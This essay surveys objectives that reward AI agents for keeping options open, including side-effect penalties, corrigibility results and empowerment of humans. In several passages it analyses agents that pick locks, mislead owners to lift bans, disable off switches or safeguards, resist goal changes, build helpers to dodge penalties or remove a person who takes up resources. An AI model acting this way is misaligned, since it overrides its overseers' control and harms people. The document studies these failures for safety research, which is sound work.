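A designer might have a machine infer the list from the sets people choose, instead of writing it by hand. Kreps's theorem suggests that this is possible, but the inference would be incomplete. Suppose a woman will pay as much to live near a doctor as to live near a bakery. She may think that illness is unlikely but would be very serious, or that it is likely and fairly mild. Her choice fits either belief, because a need with a probability of 1% and a score of 100 adds as much to the average as one with a probability of 10% and a score of 10. Sadowski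 (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, makes this complaint about the existing models, which can't separate what people might want from how likely they think they are to want it.

The gap matters only once the machine learns something she didn't know. Suppose it learns that the true chance of illness is 10%. Living near a doctor is then ten times as valuable as her choices implied if she had assumed 1%, but no more valuable if she had already assumed 10%. Sadowski's remedy is to observe how people's choices between sets vary with their information. If she starts paying more to live near a doctor when she hears of an epidemic, the news has probably changed how likely she thinks illness is rather than how much she would mind it. *Contingent preference for flexibility (2013)* develops a model in which the options a person expects to have depend on circumstances that anyone can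 observe, while what she will want depends on her own future taste.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, have people choose between sets of lotteries, which gives them the extra information needed to identify the list of tastes itself. They also allow for people who sometimes prefer fewer options, such as a dieter who chooses a restaurant because it has no cake on the menu. Kreps's first condition rules out this preference, so a machine that assumed the condition would keep offering her an option she would rather not have.

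A machine that inferred perfectly from behaviour would still learn only which needs people prepare for. It wouldn't correct the preferences of the girl who has never seen a school, and it would miss any need that nobody has thought of.

### When every option is equally bad

A different approach keeps the entropy of the occupancy principle but weights each action by how good it seems. The agent estimates a value *Q* for each action, which is the long-run reward it expects, and gives the action a probability proportional to exp(*Q*), so better actions get higher probabilities. Rehn (2021), in *Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, defines value freedom as the entropy of these probabilities.

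Rehn wants to explain what people ordinarily mean by a free choice. If someone on a lawn invites you to raise your arm, and nothing depends on whether you do, both choices have the same value and value freedom is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. If someone threatens to push you off a cliff unless you raise your arm, you would raise it with, say, 99% probability, and value freedom falls to about 0.08 bits. This matches how people talk about being forced to do something.

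Value freedom would be a disastrous objective because entropy depends on whether the options are equally good, not on how good they are. Rehn rates a choice between two terrible options, such as plague and cholera, as high in freedom. He suggests that people think of such a choice as unfree because they imagine a third option, having neither disease. But actually having that option would almost eliminate value freedom.

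| Options, with their estimated values | Value freedom in bits |
|---|---|
| Plague (−10), cholera (−10) | 1 |
| Plague (−10), cholera (−10), good health (0) | about 0.001 |
| Two good dinners (10 each) | 1 |

An agent that maximised value freedom would therefore refuse the cure. That is a worse choice than any that plain counting would lead to, because plain counting never scores a good option as a loss. Refusing it also breaks the first of Kreps's conditions, so no possible list of needs could justify the refusal.

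Value freedom has other faults, most of which Rehn acknowledges. Splitting one action into two with the same result increases value freedom, as the dead button did for the occupancy agent, so he says one must also consider how different the outcomes are. Value freedom also depends on the scale of the values. Two options worth 1 and 2 give 0.84 bits, but multiplying both values by ten reduces this to less than 0.001 bits, although the agent has the same choice.

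Rehn expects the desire for freedom to compete with other goals, such as eating well. He grants that a diner who finds every dish on the menu equally disgusting is badly off, however free she is. He thinks evolution gave people a desire for freedom because it helps them learn. When several options look about equally good, an agent risks little by trying an unfamiliar one.

Adding the two together repairs the worst fault. If entropy is measured in natural logarithms, its sum with the average value of the agent's action is ln Σ exp(*Q*). For plague and cholera this comes to −9.3, and adding good health as an option raises it to almost 0. Apart from a constant, economists know this sum as the average value of the best option when unpredictable tastes shift each option's value by a random amount, which is another case of Kreps's average. But if the random shifts are independent, ten identical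 dinners still score higher than one, so someone has to recognise that they are identical.

### Uses that nobody foresees

The strongest objection to counting only useful options is that a useless option may become useful later. Suppose a librarian discards every book that nobody has borrowed for fifty years, including a survey of old floods. A year later the river rises, and the survey would have shown which streets to evacuate. No reader had wanted it, a reasonable person wouldn't have asked for it, and a machine trained on borrowing records would have given it no weight, but an objective that counted every option would have kept it.

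In *Maximizing Freedom of Decision*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes considers the argument that a rich enough theory of a person's utility would already account for her future freedom. He is "deeply sceptical of such all-encompassing utility functions", and thinks that people who maximise anything usually do so in a local and fragmentary way. In many situations, he finds it reasonable to concentrate on later freedom of choice instead of present expected utility.

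Kreps's model can accommodate part of the objection. According to Dekel and colleagues, Kreps reinterpreted it in 1992 as a model of unforeseen contingencies, and Nehring (1999) also treats a preference for flexibility as a response to contingencies that people expect but cannot name. The traveller can reserve some probability for a need that isn't on her list. If she has no idea which of 100 conceivable options would meet that need, she can treat them all as equally likely to do so.

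| Probability of a need not on the list | Ten bakeries | One of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.310 | 0.903 |
| 50% | 0.217 | 0.515 |
| 95% | 0.112 | 0.079 |

The less she knows about what she will need, the more the number of options matters. But the ten bakeries are the better choice only if the chance that her list will miss what she needs is above about 90%. She could estimate that chance from experience. If 5 of the last 50 things she needed on her travels weren't on the list she made beforehand, she could start with 10%, or perhaps higher if the world is changing quickly.

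Even this overstates the value of ten bakeries, because it treats them as ten separate chances of meeting the unknown need. If one bakery doesn't help in a flood, the other nine probably won't either. A bakery, a boatyard and a library are much more likely to include something useful than ten bakeries are. So ignorance about the future is a reason to keep different kinds of things, but only a weak reason to keep many of the same kind.

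A designer can exclude some options without predicting what the agent will need. Pressing a button that isn't connected to anything has the same results as waiting, so being able to press it can't help with any goal that depends on results. This doesn't hold if the button might later be connected to something, because then pressing it isn't quite the same option as waiting.

The objection is more serious for options that are distinctive but seem worthless, such as the flood survey. Keeping them uses shelves, money and attention that could serve known needs. If the survey has one chance in ten thousand of saving a hundred lives, it saves a hundredth of a life in expectation, which easily justifies a few centimetres of shelf. The expected value of a warehouse full of blank forms might not justify the space.

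An agent with a fixed list wouldn't make this comparison. It gives the survey no weight, so it will burn the survey if that keeps the reading room slightly warmer for one evening, and adding "flood records" to the list next year won't bring the survey back.

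## How do limits on permitted actions change what an agent should optimise?

The library could protect the flood survey by forbidding the agent to burn books, even if the agent's objective gave the survey no weight. The agent would then maximise its objective within a limit, which mathematicians call constrained optimisation. But an agent may achieve more of its objective if the limit is loosened, and that can give it a reason to work against the rule.

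### The price of a limit

Suppose a valley has four gates, and a traveller wants to be able to reach as many places as possible. The first gate she opens adds 5 places, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. If the warden lets her open only two, she can add 8 places. Permission to open a third would add 2 more, so she should give up at most 2 places to get it. This maximum is called the limit's multiplier. If the warden allowed ten gates, the multiplier would be zero, because there are only four to open.

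The warden could also replace the limit with a charge. If each gate costs her 2.5 places, she will open the first two, which are worth more than that, and leave the others shut. In symbols, "maximise f subject to g ≤ c" becomes

maximise f − λg,

where f is the number of places, g is the number of gates, c is the limit and λ is the charge.

The replacement doesn't always work. Suppose there are only two gates, one behind the other, and the first adds 2 places and the second adds 5. She will open both if the charge is below 3.5 and neither if it is above 3.5, so no charge makes her stop at one.

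### Ten rooms, four of them locked

A robot could reach ten rooms in a house if every door were open. The owner forbids four of the rooms and locks them. The robot might pick the locks, or it might persuade the owner to change the rule. Whether either would benefit the robot depends on what its objective counts.

| Rooms the objective counts | Rule in force | Robot picks the locks | Owner lifts the ban |
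|---|---|---|---|
| All that the robot can get to | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Those it can get to and is currently allowed in | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Those it can get to on a fixed list of six | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The first robot gains four rooms by picking the locks. The second gains nothing by picking them, because the rooms would still be forbidden, but it gains four if the owner changes her mind, so it has a reason to flatter her, mislead her or wear her down. The third gains nothing from picking the locks or from changing the owner's mind.

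If the owner restricts only what the robot may do, its objective still gives it a reason to get around the restriction, so she has to rely on her locks and her firmness. Restricting the objective removes that reason, though she still has to decide which six rooms are useful.

She could also install a safeguard that replaces each forbidden action with a permitted one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) notes that designers often penalise the agent each time such a safeguard intervenes, and that this changes what the agent optimises. A robot penalised for every intervention would also gain by disabling the safeguard.

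*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) examines agents that can tamper with their own rewards. Its worlds contain an off switch, an action that permanently replaces the agent's reward with a higher one, and catastrophes that the original reward mistakenly scores as good. Nayebi proves that no single reward function can make an agent fully corrigible, meaning open to correction and shutdown, in all such worlds. He instead proposes five separate utilities, with obedience ranked first and the task last, weighted far enough apart that no success at the task can make up for disobedience. In the house, this would be like making the penalty for entering a forbidden room larger than the total reward the robot could gain from all the other rooms.

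### Where a fixed list fails

A robot with a fixed list of rooms still has an incentive to break the rule if doing so helps it reach one of them. Suppose the only charging point is behind a locked door. Once its battery is flat, the robot can't get to any room, so picking that lock keeps all six rooms on its list within reach. Energy, information and influence help with almost any list, so the owner still needs the lock.

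The list also makes the robot harder to correct. If she wants to replace the kitchen on the list with the study, the robot has a reason to resist, because the change would leave it with only five of the rooms it now counts. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes an agent with a similar incentive to preserve its reward function, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a way to convert a goal into one that lets people update it.

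Finally, like the agent that would burn the flood survey, the robot would give up any of the four unlisted rooms for the smallest gain elsewhere.

### Penalising lost options

A third approach gives the agent an ordinary task and penalises it for destroying options along the way. It earns nothing for creating new ones. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward at each step as

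task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state).

The baseline is the state to compare with, d measures how far the agent has departed from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their measure d, called relative reachability, starts from R(x; y), which says how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. If the quickest route takes N steps and nothing is random, R is γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Then

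d = the average, over all states s, of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

Suppose that, in the example of the agent who could drop through a hatch into a large hall, the corridor and the hall each have 1,000 squares, and γ is 1, so that distance doesn't matter. From the hatch the agent can reach all 2,000 squares, but after dropping it can reach only the 1,000 in the hall. The penalty before weighting is therefore 0.5, and the extra room to move in the hall doesn't reduce it. A ladder back to the corridor would remove the penalty entirely, although it added almost nothing to the agent's empowerment.

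With γ at 0.99, however, a town 1,000 squares away has a reachability of only 0.00004 even before the drop, so losing it hardly matters. The discount factor therefore raises the same problem as a short horizon.

Penalising a fall in empowerment could miss the loss of a reachable state. Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent could make one state unreachable and another reachable, leaving its empowerment unchanged. Relative reachability registers the loss because it compares the states one by one.

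They prefer a penalty to an absolute rule because some tasks require irreversible actions. A rule that the agent must always be able to return to its starting state would forbid making an omelette, because the agent can't unbreak the eggs. With a suitable penalty weight β, the agent would break eggs to make an omelette but wouldn't break a vase to save a few seconds.

### Compared with what?

Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in small grid worlds. In one, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a customer while the agent walks to a goal. In another, a vase will break if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The table shows how agents using relative reachability with a discount behaved.

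| Baseline state | Sushi world | Vase world |
|---|---|---|
| Where the agent started | Took the sushi off the belt | Saved the vase |
| Where things would be if it had never acted | Left the sushi alone | Saved the vase, then put it back on the belt |
| Where things would be if it had skipped its last action | Left the sushi alone | Saved the vase |

With the first baseline, the agent is penalised for any irreversible change, including a customer eating a meal. With the second, it is repeatedly penalised for keeping a vase intact that would otherwise have broken, so it collects its reward and then lets the vase break. The third baseline, known as stepwise inaction, avoids both problems because the agent is penalised only once for each action. To detect delayed harm, such as a vase breaking after the agent puts it on the belt, the calculation also has to simulate what happens after the action.

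In a third environment, the agent had to push a box out of the way to reach its goal. Whichever way it pushed, it couldn't restore the exact starting state, so a penalty for making that state unreachable was the same for every push. With that penalty, the agent took the shorter route and left the box stuck in a corner. Relative reachability penalised this more, because leaving the box in the corner ruled out more future positions, so the agent took the longer route.

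The researchers chose each β by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. A designer who has not foreseen a side effect won't have such a measure.

### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a main goal and a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. The agent maximises

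R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing),

where R is the reward for the main goal and "nothing" is the action of doing nothing. The fraction measures how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue the other goals. Like POWER, it uses many goals to measure what an agent can do, but it penalises change in either direction.

| What the agent should do | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility, losses only | Attainable utility, all changes |
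|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Avoid bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Leave its off switch working | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Save a vase without putting it back | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Let a pallet reach a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The relative reachability agent in these tests used the "never acted" baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that it would also pass every test if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains as well as losses.

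The off switch shows why the penalty covers gains as well as losses. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, disabling the switch leaves the agent better able to pursue almost every goal, so a penalty for losses alone doesn't deter it. The comparison with doing nothing must also extend far enough ahead to include the shutdown. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, the discount factor γ is 0.996, and the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch. Disabling it on the first step changes the attainable reward by 250 compared with shutdown, but by only 1 compared with waiting one step, because the agent could still disable the switch on the second.

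Most surprisingly, the auxiliary goals were random, each assigning every state a number between 0 and 1. Nobody had specified that crates or people mattered, yet five such goals were enough in the crate world. This supports the idea that options help with almost any goal, since losing them seems to make almost any goal harder to achieve.

The penalty can also stop an agent from finishing its task. In most of these worlds, reaching the goal is worth 1 and ends the episode, so the agent can no longer pursue any auxiliary goal. The fraction is then 1, which makes finishing worth 1 − λ. That is 0.33 at λ = 0.67, but when λ was above 1, the agent never finished.

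### What the penalties miss

An agent with a penalty and no task can easily avoid the penalty by doing nothing. *RLVP* (2026) reports that task success fell to zero in every run when the researchers trained an agent on a penalty alone.

Doing nothing isn't always safe either. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) gives the example of a car on a motorway, where an idle driver will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues add that if the car is about to crash in the baseline anyway, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee inside it.

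The stepwise baseline can also discourage an agent from undoing the effects of its own actions. Suppose a robot opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door behind it. The robot receives the penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. The "never acted" baseline would reward closing the door, but it would also reward putting the rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither baseline separates good repairs from bad ones.

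A penalty based on the size of a change doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In one example, a chemical plant is penalised for the mass of waste it releases, so it switches to a reaction that produces less waste, but most of that waste is toxic. The plant would also have no reason to remove carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so for free. To avoid this, designers must specify which changes matter, a judgement that using random goals seemed to make unnecessary.

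An agent could also build a helper. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent never receives a penalty for doing nothing, so once the helper is running, the agent can stay idle and avoid penalties whatever the helper does. The agent also receives no penalty for building the helper if it can program the helper so that the agent's own ability to pursue the auxiliary goals never changes.

Even with a good measure, designers have to set its weight, λ, which Lindner and colleagues describe as a multiplier on an implied set of constraints. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. But as with the two gates, the agent may jump from doing nothing to doing too much, and the range of useful weights may be too narrow to find safely.

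### Recent work on penalties

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the weight adjust itself. Several overseers score each possible action, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a safe default. If an action is worth 6 more than the default and its penalty is 2, any weight above 3 rules it out. Overman and Bayati prove that above some finite weight the agent always takes the default, provided there are finitely many situations and every other action has some penalty. After each step, the weight changes by

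η × (loss − target),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If η is 0.1 and the target is one violation in ten steps, a violation with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.09, and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in ten is a violation.

They tried this in a text adventure whose actions carry labels for harm, deception and other ethical violations.

| Rule for choosing actions | Violation rate | Average reward |
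|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The rewards have error margins of 7 to 13 points, so the small differences mean little, but the strictest target clearly reduced the agent's reward. In a second test, the researchers told a coding agent to misbehave, and the method kept its violations close to most targets. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is a poor way to prevent very rare catastrophes. One disaster in a thousand steps would meet a 5% target. The overseers can score anything, so the penalty no longer has to measure lost options.

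*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalises only negative effects. That lets an agent make improvements, but in the earlier tests, agents penalised only for losses disabled their off switches.

For software agents that use tools, the practical question is often whether anyone can undo an action. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of action:

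- Some change nothing, such as reading a calendar.
- Some have an exact inverse, such as moving an appointment.
- Some allow only compensation, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- Some allow neither, such as publishing a secret.

*Can You Undo It?* (2026) classifies agents' actions by reversibility. It argues that once an agent has taken an action of the third or fourth kind, no later planning can avoid the difficulty of reversing course. Designers can reduce that difficulty only by changing the tools or postponing irreversible steps. Actions that undo earlier ones inflate a count of action sequences, but they are valuable here because they let an agent correct a mistake.

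Designers can also take a tool away. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) treats this as the extreme case of training an agent not to produce certain actions. Unlike a rule, removing a tool changes what the agent can do, although an agent that could get the tool back would still have a reason to do so.

### Ulysses and the burnt bridge

An agent can also have good reasons to give up some of its own options. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without going to them. An agent that only wanted many options would refuse to be tied, unless it foresaw that it would lose even more options by drowning. Ulysses agrees to it because he expects to choose badly once he hears them.

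The economist Thomas Schelling showed that giving up an option can help even someone who would use it sensibly, because other people respond to what he can do. Suppose a general holds a hill with a bridge behind him. Keeping the hill in peace is worth 3 to him, retreating is worth 1 and fighting is worth 0. If the enemy attacks, it gains 2 if he retreats and loses 1 if he fights. While the bridge stands, the enemy expects him to retreat, so it attacks and he gets 1. If he burns the bridge in full view, the enemy knows he will have to fight, so it stays away and he gets 3.

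Kreps's model can't explain this, because nobody in it reacts to the options that someone else has.

### Temptation and the cost of looking

An unwanted option can do harm even if the person never takes it. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a formula for this in 2001. Each option x has a value u(x) in the person's considered judgement and a temptation v(x). Then

value of a menu = the largest u(x) + v(x) on it − the largest v(y) on it.

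Suppose that, for the dieter who prefers a restaurant without cake, salad has a value of 5 and a temptation of 0, and cake has a value of 2 and a temptation of 2.

| Menu | What she eats | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | Salad | 5 |
| Salad and cake | Salad | 3 |
| Cake | Cake | 2 |

When the menu has both salad and cake, she still eats the salad, but having to resist the cake lowers the menu's value to her by 2. If the cake's temptation were 4, she would eat it, and the menu would be worth no more to her than cake alone.

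Cote deals with weakness of will by measuring how accessible each option is, so a person's freedom depends on how capable she is of taking her options as well as on how many she has. A salad might then add less to a dieter's freedom when there is cake beside it, because the cake makes the salad harder to choose.

Options also take time to examine. Suppose the quality of each is a random number between 0 and 1, and examining one subtracts 0.01 from the result. The best of n options averages n/(n + 1), so someone who examines all of them can expect n/(n + 1) − 0.01n. This peaks at 0.81 with nine options and is slightly below zero with a hundred. But if she can examine nine and ignore the other 91, the extra options do her no harm. Other people can also narrow the options for her. Pomona College's *Schwartz on choice*, notes from a course that discussed Barry Schwartz's book *The Paradox of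 Choice*, mentions businesses that sell ready-made menus and shopping lists.

### Is more choice better than less?

In *Is more choice better than less?*, a 1982 essay, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues that an extra option can make you worse off even if you don't take it. He is rejecting the usual case for more choice, which, according to Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, is that an extra option can't hurt you because you can decline it. One of his examples is prenatal testing. Before parents could detect certain conditions and legally end a pregnancy, having a child with one of them was a matter of luck. Once parents can choose, other people can hold them responsible for the result and pressure them to choose one way. Parents who would never use the test still have to live with having declined it.

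The harm comes from other people's blame, as defenders of choice can reply, but the parents can't have the option without the blame unless everyone else changes. An objective that counts the extra option but not what comes with it will overstate the parents' gain.

Dworkin doesn't claim that less choice is generally better. A more common position, which *Do we have too much choice* calls the Sufficiency View, is that more choice matters only up to about the level that well-off people in rich liberal countries have today. Its defenders typically say that choice beyond that level improves neither wellbeing nor autonomy.

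In 2000, the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper reported an experiment testing whether having many options puts people off. A shop displayed either 24 jams or 6. About 60% of passing shoppers stopped at the larger display and 40% at the smaller, but only 3% of those who stopped at the larger one bought jam, compared with 30% at the smaller. So about 2 of every 100 passing shoppers bought jam when the larger display was out, and 12 when the smaller one was.

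Having no choice at all seems worse. Forbes' *I'm Pro-Choice* (2005) describes an experiment in which people who ate a chocolate the experimenter had picked were much less satisfied than people who had picked their own.

The jam result does not seem to hold generally. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne, Rainer Greifeneder and Peter Todd combined 50 experiments and found an average effect of almost zero, with large differences between studies. In 2015, Alexander Chernev, Ulf Böckenholt and Joseph Goodman examined those differences and found that too much choice was more likely to cause trouble when the options were hard to compare, the task was difficult, or people didn't know what they liked. Twenty-four jams may well put off a shopper who has never tried any of them, but probably not one who already knows they want apricot.

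## Whose possibilities should the system increase?

Most of the options discussed so far have belonged to one agent, but agents usually share a world. Suppose two people live beside a lake with four islands and one boat. Whoever has the boat can be in five places, and the other person can be in only one. Economists call the boat a rival good, because one person's use of it prevents another's. A map of the lake isn't rival, since both people can read it. An agent that maximises its own options might share the map, but it would take the boat for itself.

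### Fewer moves for the opponent

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) describes a program he wrote in 1980 to play Othello. It scored each position by adding up several features, and learned from experience how much weight to give each one. It improved greatly when he added a feature equal to the number of moves open to the program minus the number open to its opponent. After that, nobody in his university department could beat it, and its opponents often had only one or two legal moves.

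Hibbard argues that any agent with competitors will behave this way, because having more options than they do helps it achieve its goals. He imagines a company whose AI system is everyone's electronic companion. The system could limit its users' choices by not mentioning some of them, by getting a user's friends to pressure her, or by spreading gossip about people whose choices conflicted with its goals.

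His agents value options as a means to another goal. In Othello only one player can win, so every move the opponent loses helps the program. An agent whose final goal is to maximise its own options has no such general reason to restrict other people. If the person without a boat builds one, the first boat's owner loses nothing. But this agent also has no reason to leave anyone else a boat, so people keep their options only where the agent gains nothing by taking them.

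### Are destructive acts unintelligent?

Wissner-Gross is more optimistic. In Edge's *Engines Of Freedom*, he calls destructive acts highly unintelligent because they tend to be hard to reverse. But an irreversible act could reduce other people's options without reducing the system's own.

Suppose an agent that maximises its own options shares a workshop with a carpenter. The workshop has ten machines, and she always occupies four of them, so the agent can use six. With her help, it can also do some jobs that need two pairs of hands. If there are five such jobs, the agent has 11 options with her and 10 without her, so it should leave her alone. If there are only three, it has 9 options with her, so it gains one by getting rid of her, even though it can never bring her back.

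Wissner-Gross's claim therefore holds when people add more to the agent's options than they take up. This could be true of an early machine that needs people to repair and power it. It becomes less likely as the machine learns to do the two-person jobs alone.

Some harmful acts are also easy to reverse. The agent could lock the carpenter in a storeroom and keep the key. It would lose no options, because it could let her out at any time. And some irreversible acts are good, such as wiping out a disease.

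In an interview for io9's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, Wissner-Gross says that nobody yet has a general answer to whether a superintelligence of this kind would be friendly. He expects cooperation to emerge if it yields more future possibilities than competition, the same condition as in the workshop. As an example of machines competing, he cites financial trading, where he says programs compete for scarce resources and have become somewhat indifferent to the human economy. He also suggests that an AI that maximises its possible futures would try to avoid confinement.

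Wissner-Gross's second argument is meant to persuade even a selfish machine. He argues that a machine that treats people well can rationally think it more likely that it lives in a universe where higher intelligences will treat it well. This gives the machine a reason to treat people well only if it expects to meet such intelligences and takes its own conduct as evidence of theirs. Perhaps because neither argument is certain to work, he recommends that, for safety, designers consider having machines maximise humanity's freedom of action instead of their own.

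### Giving the options to people

In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani developed a version of this proposal to replace Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which tell a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. They replaced each law with a form of empowerment (roughly, an agent's control over what it later senses). A robot protects a person by maintaining her empowerment, since she can do little if she is injured. It is responsive to her if it lets her actions influence what it senses, and it preserves itself by maintaining its own empowerment. The robot doesn't need to understand a word such as "harm", but a designer still has to decide how much each form of empowerment matters when they conflict, which Asimov settled by ranking his laws.

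Later researchers looked for quantities that are easier to compute. In 2020, Yuqing Du and colleagues simulated random actions and measured how widely the resulting states varied. The automatic co-pilot that hovered instead of landing when empowerment had too much weight used this estimate. In 2022, Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues trained an "altruistic" agent to maximise the number of states that another agent could reach, for example by opening a door for it. In three simulated environments, the altruistic agent did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, although it never learned the other agent's goal.

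Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, tested a robot in a small grid world where a locked door separated a simulated person from her goal. The robot didn't know which square she wanted to reach, so its objective treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way. Almost any measure of where she could go would favour unlocking the door in this world. The robot's last move is more interesting, because a robot seeking options for itself would have had no reason to step aside.

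Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that suggest computer code. Programmers often accept a long suggestion and then have to repair the part where the assistant guessed their intentions wrongly. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the predictable parts and stop when the programmer had a real choice to make. They trained it as follows:

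1. Take a program that a person wrote, and cut it off at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how probable the person's next words were, given everything before the cut.
3. Find the longest continuation whose total probability stays above some threshold.
4. Train the assistant to produce that continuation and then stop.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. The first three have a combined probability of 0.77, but adding the fourth reduces it to 0.23. The assistant therefore learns to suggest three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

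In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. They accepted its suggestions 31% more often and deleted 26% less of what they had accepted. In a separate test on difficult problems, a simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with one trained by ordinary imitation.

These results are useful, but they support a fairly modest claim, because the training never measures what the programmer could do with her program. It treats unpredictable text as a sign that she has a decision to make, and leaves that decision to her. This works well for code, where most of the predictable text is a chore to write. It might work less well for someone who is writing to her mother and may want to choose even the predictable words herself.

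### Help at someone else's expense

All these experiments involved helping one person at a time. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In their simulations, a user, a bystander and an assistant share a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, and a new goal appears when they reach it. The assistant learns to help only the user.

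Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained each assistant with two objectives: increasing the user's influence over where things would be three steps later, and inferring the user's goal and helping her reach it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if she had less influence than she would have with an assistant that acted at random. The table shows how often this happened.

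| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's influence | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In the first two rows, the difference between the objectives is small enough to be chance. In the last two, the objective based on influence clearly does better. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes her to stop them. The other assistant assumes that the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's influence, so it already allows for her movements and has less reason to stop them.

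The assistants did harm without aiming to. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another arranged the boxes into a narrow passage and stood in it. In a third layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it never helped the user.

The assistant did nothing to the trapped bystander, but she counts as disempowered because an assistant moving boxes at random would sometimes have freed her by accident. She would have lost nothing if the comparison were with having no assistant. As with penalties for side effects, the researcher's choice of baseline determines whether neglect counts as harm.

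The obvious remedy is to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's influence. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 layouts. Helping only the user had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new objective increased the bystander's influence in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. They gave both people equal weight, and they point out that there is no correct answer to whose influence should come first. With many bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them could do.

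### Adding up options across people

Even with equal weights, designers have to choose what to add up. Suppose a machine can carry out one of three plans, which leave Ann and Ben with different numbers of options.

| Ann's options | Ben's options | Total options | Total bits | Sum of 1/options (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 16 | 18 | 5 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 30 | 31 | 4.91 | 1.03 |

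Adding up options favours the third plan, which leaves Ann with no choice. Adding up bits, as Yang and colleagues did, favours the second. Adding up reciprocals favours the first, because a person with few options contributes much more to the sum than one with many.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a newer statement of Heitzig and Potham's proposal, uses a generalised form of the third rule. For each person, the robot calculates

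X = the sum, over all her possible goals, of (her chance of attaining that goal)²,

where the chance shrinks if she has to wait. X is roughly the number of goals she can choose between, and squaring gives more weight to reliable ones. If she can choose between two certain outcomes, X is 2. If she can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible results between them, X is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, the same as for someone with no choice. Her empowerment would be 1 bit in both cases.

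The robot then tries to keep the sum of 1/X^ξ over everyone low, where ξ (xi) sets how strongly it favours people with little power. The axioms behind this form include that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement, and that adding an all-powerful person to the population should change nothing.

Heitzig and Potham particularly want to protect a person's last choice. If ξ is 1 and two people have two options each, the sum is 1. If the robot left one of them with a single option, the sum would be at least 1 however many options the other gained, so the robot never has a reason to do it. But this protection can fail with three people. The sum then starts at 1.5, and leaving one person with a single option reduces it if the other two end up with more than four options each.

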